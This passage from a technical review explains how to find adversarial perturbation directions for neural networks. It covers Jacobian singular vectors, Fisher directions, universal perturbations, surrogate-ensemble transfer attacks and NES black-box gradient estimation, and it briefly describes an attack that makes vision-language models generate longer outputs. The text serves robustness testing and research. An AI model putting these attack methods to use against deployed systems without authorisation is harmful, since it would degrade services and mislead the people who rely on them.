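A small perturbation δ moves the logits by about Jδ. The leading singular vector, v₁, is the unit vector δ that makes ‖Jδ‖₂ largest. The length it achieves is σ₁, the largest singular value, also known as the spectral norm of J. The full singular value decomposition is:

J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the logit space, and the σᵢ are ordered from largest to smallest. A step of length ε along vᵢ moves the logits by εσᵢ along uᵢ. The two-input classifier has the Jacobian diag(2, 1), so its leading singular vector is (1, 0), with σ₁ = 2, and its second is (0, 1), with σ₂ = 1.

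For an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 logits, J has about 150 million entries. Power iteration finds v₁ without writing them out:

1. Draw a random unit vector v.
2. Compute Jv, a Jacobian-vector product, and rescale it to length 1 to get u.
3. Compute Jᵀu, a vector-Jacobian product, and rescale it to length 1 to get the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until v stops changing. The length of Jv is then σ₁.

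Step 3 is an ordinary backward pass that starts from u instead of the derivative of a loss. Step 2 sends a change v forward through the linearised network to get Jv. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) describes how to do this in software that offers only backward passes. The number v·(Jᵀu) is linear in u, so differentiating it with respect to u gives Jv.

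For the two-input classifier, iterating from (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.949, 0.316), then (0.997, 0.083), then (0.9998, 0.021). Each round multiplies the ratio of the second entry to the first by (σ₂/σ₁)², which is 1/4 here. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are nearly equal, but then any mixture of v₁ and v₂ moves the output almost as far as v₁ does, so stopping early reduces the output change only slightly.

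When there are few classes, a more direct method is to compute the whole Jacobian with one backward pass per logit, which takes ten passes for CIFAR-10. A standard singular value decomposition then gives all the singular vectors at once.

### How it differs from the gradient

Let e be the derivative of the harm with respect to the logits. By the chain rule, the input gradient is Jᵀe, and substituting the decomposition of J gives:

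Jᵀe = σ₁(u₁·e)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·e)v₂ + …

The gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the singular directions vᵢ. Each weight depends on the corresponding singular value and on how far e points along uᵢ. Unless all the other singular values are zero, the gradient lies along v₁ only when e lies along u₁.

In the two-input classifier, the harm is the negative margin, z₂ − z₁, so e = (−1, 1), which lies at 45° to u₁ = (1, 0). The weights are 2 × (−1) on v₁ and 1 × 1 on v₂, which gives the gradient (−2, 1).

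| Unit direction | Distance the logits move | Fall in margin | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vector, (−1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient, (−0.89, 0.45) | 1.84 | 2.24 | 0.671 |

The singular vector v₁ is the direction that changes the output most, but the worst direction for misclassification is the gradient. The sign of the singular vector is also undetermined, because v₁ and −v₁ move the logits equally far. Stepping along (1, 0) instead of (−1, 0) would make the correct prediction more secure, so a tester needs to try both signs.

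The input direction that changes the logits most can leave the predicted class unchanged. Suppose a classifier has logits z₁ = 10x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 10x₁ − x₂. The leading right singular vector of the Jacobian is (1, 0), with σ₁ ≈ 14.1. A step along it changes both logits by the same amount, so the margin, z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, and the softmax probabilities stay the same. A step along the second singular vector, (0, 1), can change the class, although its singular value is only about 1.41.

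### What repeated attacks find

A single gradient can miss the leading singular vector, but Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that many gradient steps find it under certain conditions.

When PGD maximises the change in the logits, ½‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖², and the whole ℓ2 ball of radius ε lies within one linear piece of the network, the objective equals ½‖Jδ‖², where J is the Jacobian of the logits at x. Its gradient is JᵀJδ. If the step is so large that the previous δ has a negligible effect on the sum, projecting back onto the ball gives a vector of length ε in the direction of JᵀJδ, so each PGD step is one round of power iteration on JᵀJ. The attack needs a random start because the gradient is zero at δ = 0.

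The proof doesn't cover cross-entropy, for which e is the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. With two classes this vector always points along (−1, 1), so in a linear network the perturbation would not turn towards v₁, however many steps were taken. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether ordinary attacks on deep networks line up with singular vectors.

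Using ten-step attacks on a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues found that the perturbations aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors of the last hidden layer's Jacobian, and less strongly with later ones. This held for networks trained in several ways, but the singular vectors of a random network showed no such pattern. The comparison leaves out the final weights, which determine how a change in the last hidden layer affects the prediction.

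Some alignment with v₁ would appear even if the attack never converged to it. For example, if the two singular values are 10 and 1 and e points equally along u₁ and u₂, the gradient's components along v₁ and v₂ are in the ratio 10:1, and the cosine of its angle to v₁ is 0.995. Roth and colleagues argue that one gradient is still generally too poor an approximation, and that this is why training on one-step attacks doesn't protect enough against iterated ones. Their explanation is most plausible when several singular values are similar, because the choice of e then matters more.

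Their training experiment is better evidence that σ₁ matters for robustness. They penalized σ₁² at the training inputs, and the resulting networks were as robust to attacks as adversarially trained networks with the same clean accuracy. Penalizing the spectral norms of the individual weight matrices barely helped. The product of those norms is an upper bound on σ₁ at every input, but it can be far larger than σ₁ near real images. The experiment's main weakness is that it used ten-step attacks, which can overestimate robustness.

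### Other norms, and one perturbation for many images

The (p,q)-singular vector generalises v₁ to other norms. It maximises ‖Jδ‖_q subject to ‖δ‖ₚ = 1, so the p-norm measures the perturbation and the q-norm measures the output change. Roth and colleagues list the maximum for each common pair of p and q.

| Budget | Output change in ℓ1 | Output change in ℓ2 | Output change in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
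| ℓ1 | largest ℓ1 norm of a column | largest ℓ2 norm of a column | largest ℓ∞ norm of a column |
| ℓ2 | NP-hard | largest singular value | largest ℓ2 norm of a row |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | largest ℓ1 norm of a row |

With an ℓ1 budget, the tester only needs to try each input on its own, which means checking each column of J. When the output norm is ℓ∞, only the logit that moves furthest counts, so the tester solves the gradient problem for each row of J and keeps the best result. An ℓ∞ budget with an ℓ2 output norm is harder because the maximum lies at a corner of a cube with 2ⁿ corners.

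For the two-input classifier, the set of allowed perturbations has only four corners. Each corner moves the logits by √5 per unit of budget, but (−1, 1) reaches the class boundary at a budget of 0.5, (−1, −1) reaches it at 1.5, and the other two move away from it. So even after changing the norm, how far a perturbation moves the logits doesn't determine whether it changes the class.

For the NP-hard cases testers use a generalised power method. With an ℓ∞ budget, each round replaces v by

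sign(Jᵀψ(Jv))

where ψ raises the absolute value of each entry to the power q − 1 and keeps its sign. For q = 2 it leaves Jv unchanged. Each round thus resembles an FGSM step whose output direction comes from the current perturbation instead of from a loss. The method may settle on a corner that isn't the best one.

Khrulkov and Oseledets used the power method to build universal perturbations, which are single perturbations that change a network's predictions on many different images. They choose the perturbation δ that maximises the sum of ‖J(xⱼ)δ‖_q^q over a batch of images xⱼ, where J(xⱼ) is the Jacobian of a chosen layer at xⱼ. This is equivalent to stacking the Jacobians into one tall matrix and finding its (p,q)-singular vector. For 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, the matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, but the power method only needs to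 compute its products with vectors, so the matrix never has to be stored.

Khrulkov and Oseledets used Jacobians of hidden layers instead of the logits, reasoning that a large disturbance early in the network would change the prediction. With q = 10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 out of 255, they computed perturbations from 64 images and tested them on 50,000. The best perturbations changed the predictions of VGG-19 on 60% of the images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. Sixteen images were enough to reach 56% on VGG-19, whereas Khrulkov and Oseledets report that an earlier method needed roughly 3,000 for similar results. The perturbations also worked on other networks, sometimes better than perturbations computed from those networks.

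A larger singular value didn't reliably mean a more harmful perturbation, though.

| VGG-19 layer | Singular value | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, first convolution | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second convolution | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, third convolution | 3,064 | 52% |

Khrulkov and Oseledets observe that networks with larger singular values tended to be easier to fool. However, in the four layers they tabulate for both VGG-16 and VGG-19, VGG-16 has the larger singular values, although VGG-19 was easier to fool. Hidden-layer singular values also depend on an arbitrary scale. In a ReLU network without normalisation layers, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the first layer's singular values ten times larger.

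### The Fisher direction

Logits are a poor scale for measuring output change, as the example with 10x₁ in both logits showed. An alternative is to compare the predicted probabilities before and after the perturbation. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ pₖ(x) log[pₖ(x)/pₖ(x + δ)]

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. To find the direction that increases it fastest, let qₖ be the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the input and expand the divergence around δ = 0. The first-order term is −Σ pₖqₖ·δ. Since pₖqₖ is the gradient of pₖ and the probabilities always sum to 1, this term vanishes. The second derivatives of the pₖ also sum to zero, which leaves:

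KL ≈ ½ Σ pₖ(qₖ·δ)² = ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Σ pₖqₖqₖᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which statisticians use to measure how sharply a probability distribution depends on a parameter. Here, the parameter is the network's input. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the perturbation that maximizes the divergence lies along the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue, λ, and the divergence is about ½ε²λ.

The Fisher information matrix also equals Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. The middle factor maps an equal shift in all logits to zero, so the Fisher direction does not depend on changes that softmax cancels. For the classifier with 10x₁ in both logits, the Fisher direction is (0, 1), which is the direction that can change the class.

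With two classes, F has one non-zero eigenvalue, λ = p₁p₂‖∇g‖², and its eigenvector points along the margin gradient ∇g. The two-input classifier has p₁ = 0.82 and p₂ = 0.18, so λ is 0.75. At ε = 0.1, the approximation gives a divergence of 0.0037. The exact value is 0.0039 for a step towards the boundary and 0.0036 for a step away from it.

The Fisher direction can differ from both the loss gradient and the margin gradient with as few as three classes. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.80 and a constant logit. Rival A has probability 0.15, and its logit rises by 1 per unit of x₁. Rival B has probability 0.05, and its logit rises by 3 per unit of x₂. If all three logits are linear, the distances to the first class boundary are as follows.

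| Direction | Unit vector | Distance to a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Margin gradient | (1, 0) | 1.67 |
| Loss gradient | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.31 |
| Fisher direction | (−0.07, 1.00) | 0.93 |

The margin gradient points toward A, the more probable rival, and the loss gradient mixes the directions toward A and B. The Fisher direction points mostly toward B, whose steeper slope outweighs its lower probability. The distance to the boundary along it is very close to the true minimum of 0.92. DeepFool would also choose B. The Fisher direction won't always work this well, because it depends on how the probabilities change, not on where the boundary lies.

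*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) turned this direction into the one-step spectral attack. The attack finds the leading eigenvector by power iteration, replacing δ in each round with Σ pₖ(qₖ·δ)qₖ and rescaling it. It then computes the loss at x + δ and reverses the perturbation if the loss has not risen. This check is needed because δ and −δ give the same value of δᵀFδ. The sum runs over all classes, so on ImageNet Zhao and colleagues estimated it from a random sample of classes, with about one draw for every five classes. This cut the computing time from 47.8 seconds to 3.2 seconds.

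### Working with a K × K matrix

F has a row and a column for every input, which for an ImageNet classifier means over 22 billion entries. It nevertheless contains only K gradients, one for each class, and a tester can use this to shrink the problem exactly. Let A be the matrix whose columns are √pₖ·qₖ. Then F = AAᵀ, while AᵀA is a K × K matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues. If w is an eigenvector of AᵀA with eigenvalue λ, multiplying AᵀAw = λw by A gives:

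AAᵀ(Aw) = λ(Aw)

So Aw is the corresponding eigenvector of F. For CIFAR-10, this means finding an eigenvector of a 10 × 10 matrix instead of a 3,072 × 3,072 one. The tester still has to compute the K gradients, and with 1,000 classes those backward passes take up most of the computation.

*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this reduction to generate training images. It takes the sign of each entry of Aw and multiplies it by ε to fill an ℓ∞ budget. The result is the exact maximiser of δᵀFδ when F has only one non-zero eigenvalue, as with two classes, but not in general. The algorithm as written also does not choose between the eigenvector and its negative, so its perturbation can make the correct class more probable.

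An earlier K × K method is not equivalent. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) writes F as JᵀGJ, where J is here the Jacobian of the probabilities and G depends only on the probabilities. The method then penalises the trace of G during training and leaves J out. This trace is Σ 1/pₖ, which grows as the network becomes confident. The leading eigenvalue of F can shrink instead, because a confident network's probabilities may hardly respond to the input. The penalty may be useful as a defence, but G gives a tester no direction in which to perturb the input.

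### Scoring robustness without an attack

The largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix F summarises local sensitivity in one number. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose averaging it over a set of inputs to measure robustness independently of the choice of attack. A lower average should mean a more robust network. They also propose averaging the eigenvalue's reciprocal, in which case a higher average should mean a more robust network.

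They report a strong correlation with vulnerability to attacks. Their CIFAR-10 evidence comes from four networks, which they attacked with 20 steps of PGD and 20 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW).

| Network | Average eigenvalue | Average reciprocal | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
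| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

Ranking the networks by the average reciprocal gives the same order as ranking them by CW success. Ranking by the average eigenvalue swaps ResNet18 and ViT-B-16, and neither ranking matches the order under PGD. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had been trained against a different attack, but an attack-independent measure should predict resistance to unfamiliar attacks. With four networks, two unrelated rankings would match exactly by chance one time in 24.

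Zhang and colleagues' other comparisons give mixed evidence on whether networks with higher average eigenvalues are easier to attack. Adversarial training lowered a ResNet18's average eigenvalue by 66% and the CW success rate by 68%, which supports this link. Across three datasets, though, the ResNet18 for medical images had the highest average eigenvalue (5.95) and the lowest CW success rate (37%), while the ImageNet ResNet18 had an average eigenvalue of 1.11 and a CW success rate of 95%. They also rank four architectures using upper bounds on the Jacobian. VGG16 is the second least robust in that ranking, but it was the most robust in the CIFAR-10 measurements.

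A low leading eigenvalue can also reflect high confidence rather than robustness. Multiplying both logits of the two-input classifier by 10 leaves every prediction and the distance to the boundary (0.671) unchanged. But the margin at the original input rises to 15, p₂ falls to about 0.0000003, and the leading eigenvalue drops from 0.75 to 0.00015. By this measure the classifier becomes about 5,000 times more robust, although only its confidence has changed. Overconfidence also shrinks the cross-entropy gradient that PGD usually follows, so it can cause both a low eigenvalue and a failed PGD attack.

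The measure also does not save computation. On a ResNet18 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it took about three times as long as the PGD attack. It is probably better used as a diagnostic for comparing inputs or directions within one network.

### How many directions matter

A singular vector or an eigenvector gives one direction, but a network may be vulnerable along several. In the linear approximation, the number of classes, K, limits how many there are. J has at most K non-zero singular values, and softmax ignores a shift common to all logits. All first-order changes to the probabilities therefore come from a subspace of at most K − 1 input dimensions, which is nine for a ten-class network.

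Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, tested a subspace of similar size on MNIST. For each image, they computed seven directions, out of a possible 784, from the network's weights and activations without differentiating. They then ran AutoAttack on a convolutional network with a perturbation budget of a tenth of each image's ℓ2 norm, and the attack succeeded on 28.01% of the test images. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven-dimensional subspace lowered the success rate to 9.20%, while removing the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace lowered it only to 25.42%.

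The seven directions thus account for about two thirds of the successful attacks. This is a count of images, not the share of each perturbation that lay in the subspace. Many successful perturbations end just past the class boundary, so removing even a small useful component can restore the correct prediction. The random subspaces show this effect on a small scale, since removing them also undid some attacks even though they contained less than 1% of the dimensions.

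Attacking along the seven directions was much less effective than removing them. Johnson and Rim perturbed images forward and backward along each direction separately, at up to three times AutoAttack's perturbation budget. These attacks succeeded on 7.79% of images, against 1.88% for random vectors. Searching for the best combination of the seven would have been a stronger attack, but they did not try it. The directions also do not depend on the correct class, so they indicate where the output is sensitive but not where the decision boundary lies. It is unknown whether so few dimensions would account for as many attacks on larger images.

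### Spectral in the sense of frequency

In work on images, "spectral" can refer either to the singular values of a matrix or to an image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves are gradual changes in brightness, and high-frequency waves are fine stripes. A Fourier direction is a perturbation made of one such wave.

In a frequency-basis test, the tester adds one wave at a time, always with the same norm, and records the error rate for each frequency. A 32 × 32 greyscale image has only 1,024 independent waves, so the tester can try them all. The directions are the same for every network, which makes comparisons easy, and the results show what scale of pattern a network is sensitive to. However, the test is a weak search for the worst case. Under linearisation, no single wave of unit length can move the logits further than σ₁, and the test can miss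 a harmful mixture of waves when each wave does little harm alone.

The two meanings coincide for a single convolution with one channel that wraps around at the edges of the image. Its singular vectors can be chosen to be waves, and its singular values are the magnitudes of the filter's response at each frequency. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour has a singular value of 2 for the alternating pattern +1, −1, +1, −1 and 0 for a uniform change in brightness. A filter that averages the two pixels has a singular value of 0 for the alternating pattern and 1 for the uniform change. ReLUs and multiple channels break this correspondence, so the leading singular vector of a whole network is generally a mixture of frequencies that depends on the input.

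The perturbations that attacks produce seem to vary in frequency. Khrulkov and Oseledets saw edge-like patterns in their universal perturbations and noted that the perturbed images contained many new edges, which are rich in high frequencies. The ℓ2 perturbations that Johnson and Rim found on MNIST were much smoother, like digits written in pencil and smudged. Both descriptions are judgements by eye, and the experiments used different norms, networks and datasets, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference.

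## Directions taken from ensembles of models or of perturbed inputs

Gradients, singular vectors and Fisher directions all depend on derivatives of the network under test, called the target. A tester who can run the target but not differentiate it can instead find a direction using a model ensemble or a perturbation ensemble. With a model ensemble, the tester combines the gradients of several other networks, called surrogates, into one perturbation in the hope that it also fools the target. With a perturbation ensemble, the tester runs perturbed copies of one input through the target and works out a harmful direction from the responses. Both differ from an ensemble of attacks, where the tester runs several attacks and keeps the most harmful result.

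### Why perturbations transfer

A perturbation that fools one network often fools others trained on similar data. Researchers call this transfer, and attacks that rely on it assume the networks have similar gradients.

A simplified model shows what a tester gains from several surrogates. Suppose every network's gradient has length 1 and is the sum of a part common to all networks and an individual part, and that the individual parts are perpendicular to the common part and to each other. Let c be the squared length of the common part, so that the gradients of any two networks have a cosine of c. Averaging over N surrogates keeps the common part and cuts the squared length of the individual part from 1 − c to (1 − c)/N. The cosine between the average and the target's gradient is then:

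c/√(c + (1 − c)/N)

With c = 0.1, the cosine is 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.18 for four and 0.26 for twenty, and it cannot exceed √0.1 ≈ 0.32. Under linearisation, this cosine equals the perturbation's gain on the target divided by the largest gain possible at the same ℓ2 norm. Each extra surrogate therefore helps less than the one before, and extra surrogates don't help if c is zero.

The choice of surrogates matters because averaging over them also keeps anything they share with each other but not with the target. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), which attacks object detectors, therefore selects surrogates by the cosine similarity between candidate models' gradients. It starts with the least similar pair and adds diverse models one at a time.

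A perturbation that barely crosses the surrogate's class boundary may not fool another model, even if the two models have similar gradients. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, each starting from different random weights. They then measured how many of the perturbations that fooled one network also fooled another.

| Attack | Share that transferred | Average ℓ2 size |
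|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.9% | 1.41 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 82.9% | 0.99 |
| DeepFool | 5.5% | 0.41 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 3.9% | 0.18 |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 stop at the class boundary, which lies in a slightly different place in each network, so a perturbation that fools one network may not fool another. A tester who wants perturbations to transfer should use the whole perturbation budget.

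Gradient similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why perturbations transfer better one way than the other. Ravikumar and colleagues found that perturbations made on VGG networks transferred to ResNets better than the reverse. They also found that Carlini–Wagner perturbations (κ = 30) made on a VGG11 trained with SGD fooled VGG11s trained with Adam 86.2% of the time, against 5.4% in the other direction. Much of that gap is probably because the perturbations made on SGD-trained networks were about three times as large. With PGD, which had the same ℓ∞ budget in both directions, the rates were 77.5% and 64.5%.

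### Combining the surrogates

The tester can average the surrogates' probabilities, logits or losses and then differentiate the average. According to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, Liu and colleagues introduced averaging probabilities, and Dong and colleagues added the other two methods. The tester can also compute each surrogate's gradient separately and average only the signs.

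With two classes and cross-entropy loss, each of the first three methods produces a weighted sum of the surrogates' margin gradients. In the table, p is the probability a surrogate assigns to the correct class. The last column compares a surrogate that the attack has already fooled (p = 0.1) with one that is still confident in the correct class (p = 0.99).

| What the tester averages | Weight on each margin gradient | Ratio of the weights |
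|---|---|---|
| Losses | 1 − p | 90 to 1 |
| Probabilities | p(1 − p) | 9 to 1 |
| Logits | equal | 1 to 1 |

Averaging losses puts nearly all the weight on the surrogate that the attack already fools. Averaging logits avoids this but depends on their scale, so a surrogate with logits ten times larger than the others' has ten times the influence. Averaging logits is still common, and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses it with equal weights to test a new attack on pairs of surrogates.

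Ravikumar and colleagues call the general problem gradient domination. Suppose three surrogates each have a margin of 0.4, and the gradients of the harm are (5, −4), (1, 1) and (1, 2). Their average is (2.33, −0.33), which has the same signs as the first surrogate's gradient. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the best step for this average is (0.5, −0.5). It cuts the first surrogate's margin by 4.5, leaves the second's unchanged and raises the third's by 0.5, so it fools only the first. Averaging the signs of the gradients instead gives each surrogate equal weight on each input. Two of the three gradients are positive for the second input, so the step becomes (0.5, 0.5), which cuts the margins by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and fools all three surrogates.

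Averaging the gradients can work better than averaging their signs. In this example, it reduces the average margin by 1.33, compared with 1 for averaging the signs. Averaging the signs suits a tester who wants to fool as many networks as possible, while averaging the gradients is better when the target itself averages the logits of several networks.

Ravikumar and colleagues found that averaging signs succeeded up to 1.56 times as often as averaging gradients, with no extra computation. The advantage was greatest at small budgets, and by an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.03 the other methods succeeded nearly as often. However, they attacked an ensemble that classified by majority vote, using the gradients of its own members, so their result concerns fooling several known networks at once and may not carry over to an unseen one. They also tried changing only the inputs on which every network agreed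 about the sign. This became less effective as they added networks, as one would expect, because five networks with independent signs would agree on only one input in 16.

Other methods use gradient statistics to adjust the weight given to each model during the attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reports high success rates for three of these methods (AdaEA, SVRE and CWA). Attacks that save computation by using altered versions of one network as surrogates tended to do worse, which the review attributes to a lack of diversity among the surrogates.

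### How often ensemble perturbations transfer

Ensembles clearly outperformed single models in an early test. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) trained a generator network to produce universal perturbations for ImageNet classifiers, using the sum of the classifiers' losses. A generator trained on four classifiers changed the predictions of three others on 76.4% of images on average. Generators trained on only one of the four did so for between 60.2% and 71.3% of images.

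Recent results depend heavily on how closely the target resembles the surrogates. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports the following success rates for a momentum attack with four surrogates.

| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two convolutional networks | 78–79% |
| Two vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches | 30–34% |
| Four defended models | 28–42% |
| Average of all eight | 45.2% |

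*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* mainly proposes using only some of the surrogates at each step and varying the selection between steps. Using three of the four at a time gave the same average success rate as using all four and reduced memory use from 18.4 to 13.3 gigabytes.

Attacks generally succeed more often against other models when the ensemble includes more surrogates. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) increased the number of surrogates from four to six and then eight, and success against 17 target networks rose for every attack it compared. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) fits a regular relationship between the number of surrogates and success on seven unseen classifiers. But with few surrogates, the results varied widely with the models chosen, so a comparison based on a single small ensemble can mislead.

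Making the target model output a particular wrong class is much harder than causing any error. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) notes that earlier momentum attacks using a single surrogate had caused errors on up to 87.9% of images for some models, but had produced a chosen class on at most about 20%. One reason is that the perturbation has to move the input towards the region of one specific class, not just away from that of the correct class.

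Transfer success rates are lower limits on how often the target can fail, since a perturbation may fail to transfer simply because the surrogates were unlike the target.

### Estimating a gradient from perturbed copies

If the tester can query the target and see its scores, it is possible to estimate the target's own gradient. Natural evolution strategies (NES) do this with random perturbations in pairs. Let v be the gradient of the loss L at the input x, let u be a vector of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and let η be a small step size. Under linearisation:

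L(x + ηu) − L(x − ηu) ≈ 2η(v·u)

Multiplying the right-hand side by u and dividing by 2η gives u(u·v). The average of uᵢuⱼ over many draws is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the average of u(u·v) is v. With q pairs, the estimate is:

v̂ = (1/2ηq) Σ uⱼ[L(x + ηuⱼ) − L(x − ηuⱼ)]

For the two-input classifier, with the negative margin as the loss, v is (−2, 1). A pair with u = (1, 0.5) gives v·u = −1.5 and an estimate of (−1.5, −0.75), which has the wrong sign in the second entry. A pair with u = (0.5, −1) gives an estimate of (−1, 2). The average of the two estimates, (−1.25, 0.625), points in the same direction as v. Two pairs are enough because the input has only two dimensions and the two draws happen to be perpendicular and equally long.

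The error grows quickly in higher dimensions. To calculate it for a linear loss, choose axes so that v lies along the first one. The expected squared length of a single estimate is then ‖v‖² times the expected value of u₁²(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which is 3 + (n − 1) = n + 2. Subtracting the squared length of the true gradient and averaging over q independent pairs gives:

expected ‖v̂ − v‖² = ‖v‖²(n + 1)/q

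The cosine between v̂ and v is roughly 1/√(1 + (n + 1)/q). The table shows the accuracy of an estimate from 500 pairs, which take 1,000 forward passes.

| Input | Dimensions | Typical error relative to ‖v‖ | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input classifier | 2 | 0.08 | 0.997 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 2.5 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 17 | 0.06 |

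For the ImageNet photograph, NES would need about 1.3 million forward passes to estimate a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.9. Changing one pixel value at a time would give the whole gradient in 150,529 passes, and a tester with white-box access needs only one forward and one backward pass. NES is useful when the tester can start with a rough direction and correct it over many steps.

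NES also works when the loss has no useful derivative. In *VLMInferSlow*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) used it to find image perturbations that make vision-language models produce longer text and so use more computing power. The length of a text is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient, but NES only needs its value. On four models and two datasets, the attack lengthened the output by 47% to 128%. Two attacks designed for white-box access changed it by −9% to 18% when Wang and colleagues tested them in the black-box setting.

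Searching fewer dimensions, such as the weights on an ensemble of surrogates, can reduce the number of queries an attack needs. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* uses the target's responses to adjust the weights on 20 surrogates, so it searches 20 dimensions instead of one for every pixel value. Its attacks aimed at a chosen class needed three queries on average. The method can only find perturbations that some weighting of the surrogates produces, so it again depends on the surrogates resembling the target.

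### What a finite step measures

NES approximates the gradient only if η is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear across all the perturbed copies. The copies lie at an ℓ2 distance of about η√n from the original input x, which is 3.9 for an ImageNet photograph even when η = 0.01. With a larger η, NES estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over inputs around x.

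That is not always a drawback, because a difference over a finite step measures how much the output changes at that distance, which a derivative does not. In the one-input ReLU example, the derivative at δ = 0 points left, away from the misclassification at δ = 1. A pair of copies at ±0.1 gives the same wrong direction. But a pair at ±1 gives margins of −0.5 on the right and 0.5 on the left, so the search moves right, toward the misclassification. This is a reason to choose a step close to the perturbation size of interest, although a single large step can jump over a harmful region.

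### Bred vectors

Weather forecasters have a similar problem. They never know the current state of the atmosphere exactly, so they run a forecast model from several slightly different starting states, and they want perturbations that grow. Unlike a classifier, a weather model returns the same kind of object that it takes in, a state of the atmosphere. The tester can therefore feed the difference between two forecasts back in as a perturbation. Bred vectors, which Toth and Kalnay introduced in 1993, come from repeating this:

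1. Add a small random perturbation to a state from shortly before the forecast is due to start.
2. Run the model from the perturbed and the unperturbed state.
3. Subtract the unperturbed forecast from the perturbed one.
4. Rescale the difference to a fixed size.
5. Add it to the state at the next time step and return to step 2.

If the perturbation is small, steps 2 and 3 multiply it by the Jacobian J. Repeating them is power iteration on J, whereas the leading singular vector comes from power iteration on JᵀJ. The difference matters when J is not symmetric. Suppose a linear model turns (a, b) into (2a + 3b, b). Starting from (0, 1) and leaving out the rescaling, breeding gives (3, 1), (9, 1) and (21, 1), whose direction approaches (1, 0). A perturbation along (1, 0) doubles at each step, while one along the leading singular vector, (0.53, 0.85), grows by a factor of 3.7 in one step. Breeding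 tends to find perturbations that keep growing over many steps, which need not be the ones that grow most in the next step.

In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a neural weather model, the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO). They started with noise in a single variable, the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, and let the model spread it to all 74 variables over a few six-hour cycles. At each cycle they rescaled the noise in every variable to 0.35 times the model's typical error at 48 hours. They then made two starting states, one by adding the result to the original state and one by subtracting it, which kept the average unchanged.

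They also trained 29 copies of SFNO from different random weights and bred perturbations separately for each. These copies are a model ensemble in a looser sense, because they vary the forecast instead of helping to choose one perturbation. The forecasts differed too little from each other at first when they used the 29 copies alone, and after three to five days when they used bred vectors with a single copy. Using both brought the spread of the forecasts closer to their error.

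However, a method that produces good forecast ensembles does not necessarily find the worst-case perturbations. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of bred vector with two kinds of spatially smooth random noise on three neural weather models. All four methods gave similar forecasting skill, with a slight edge for the noise, and the choice of model mattered far more. But the study tuned the perturbation size for each method, whereas a worst-case test would compare the growth of perturbations of equal size. For one of the bred-vector methods, the best scale factor was a tenth of that for Gaussian noise. Faster growth of the bred vectors would explain this difference, although the methods also normalise their patterns differently.

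### Arnoldi singular vectors

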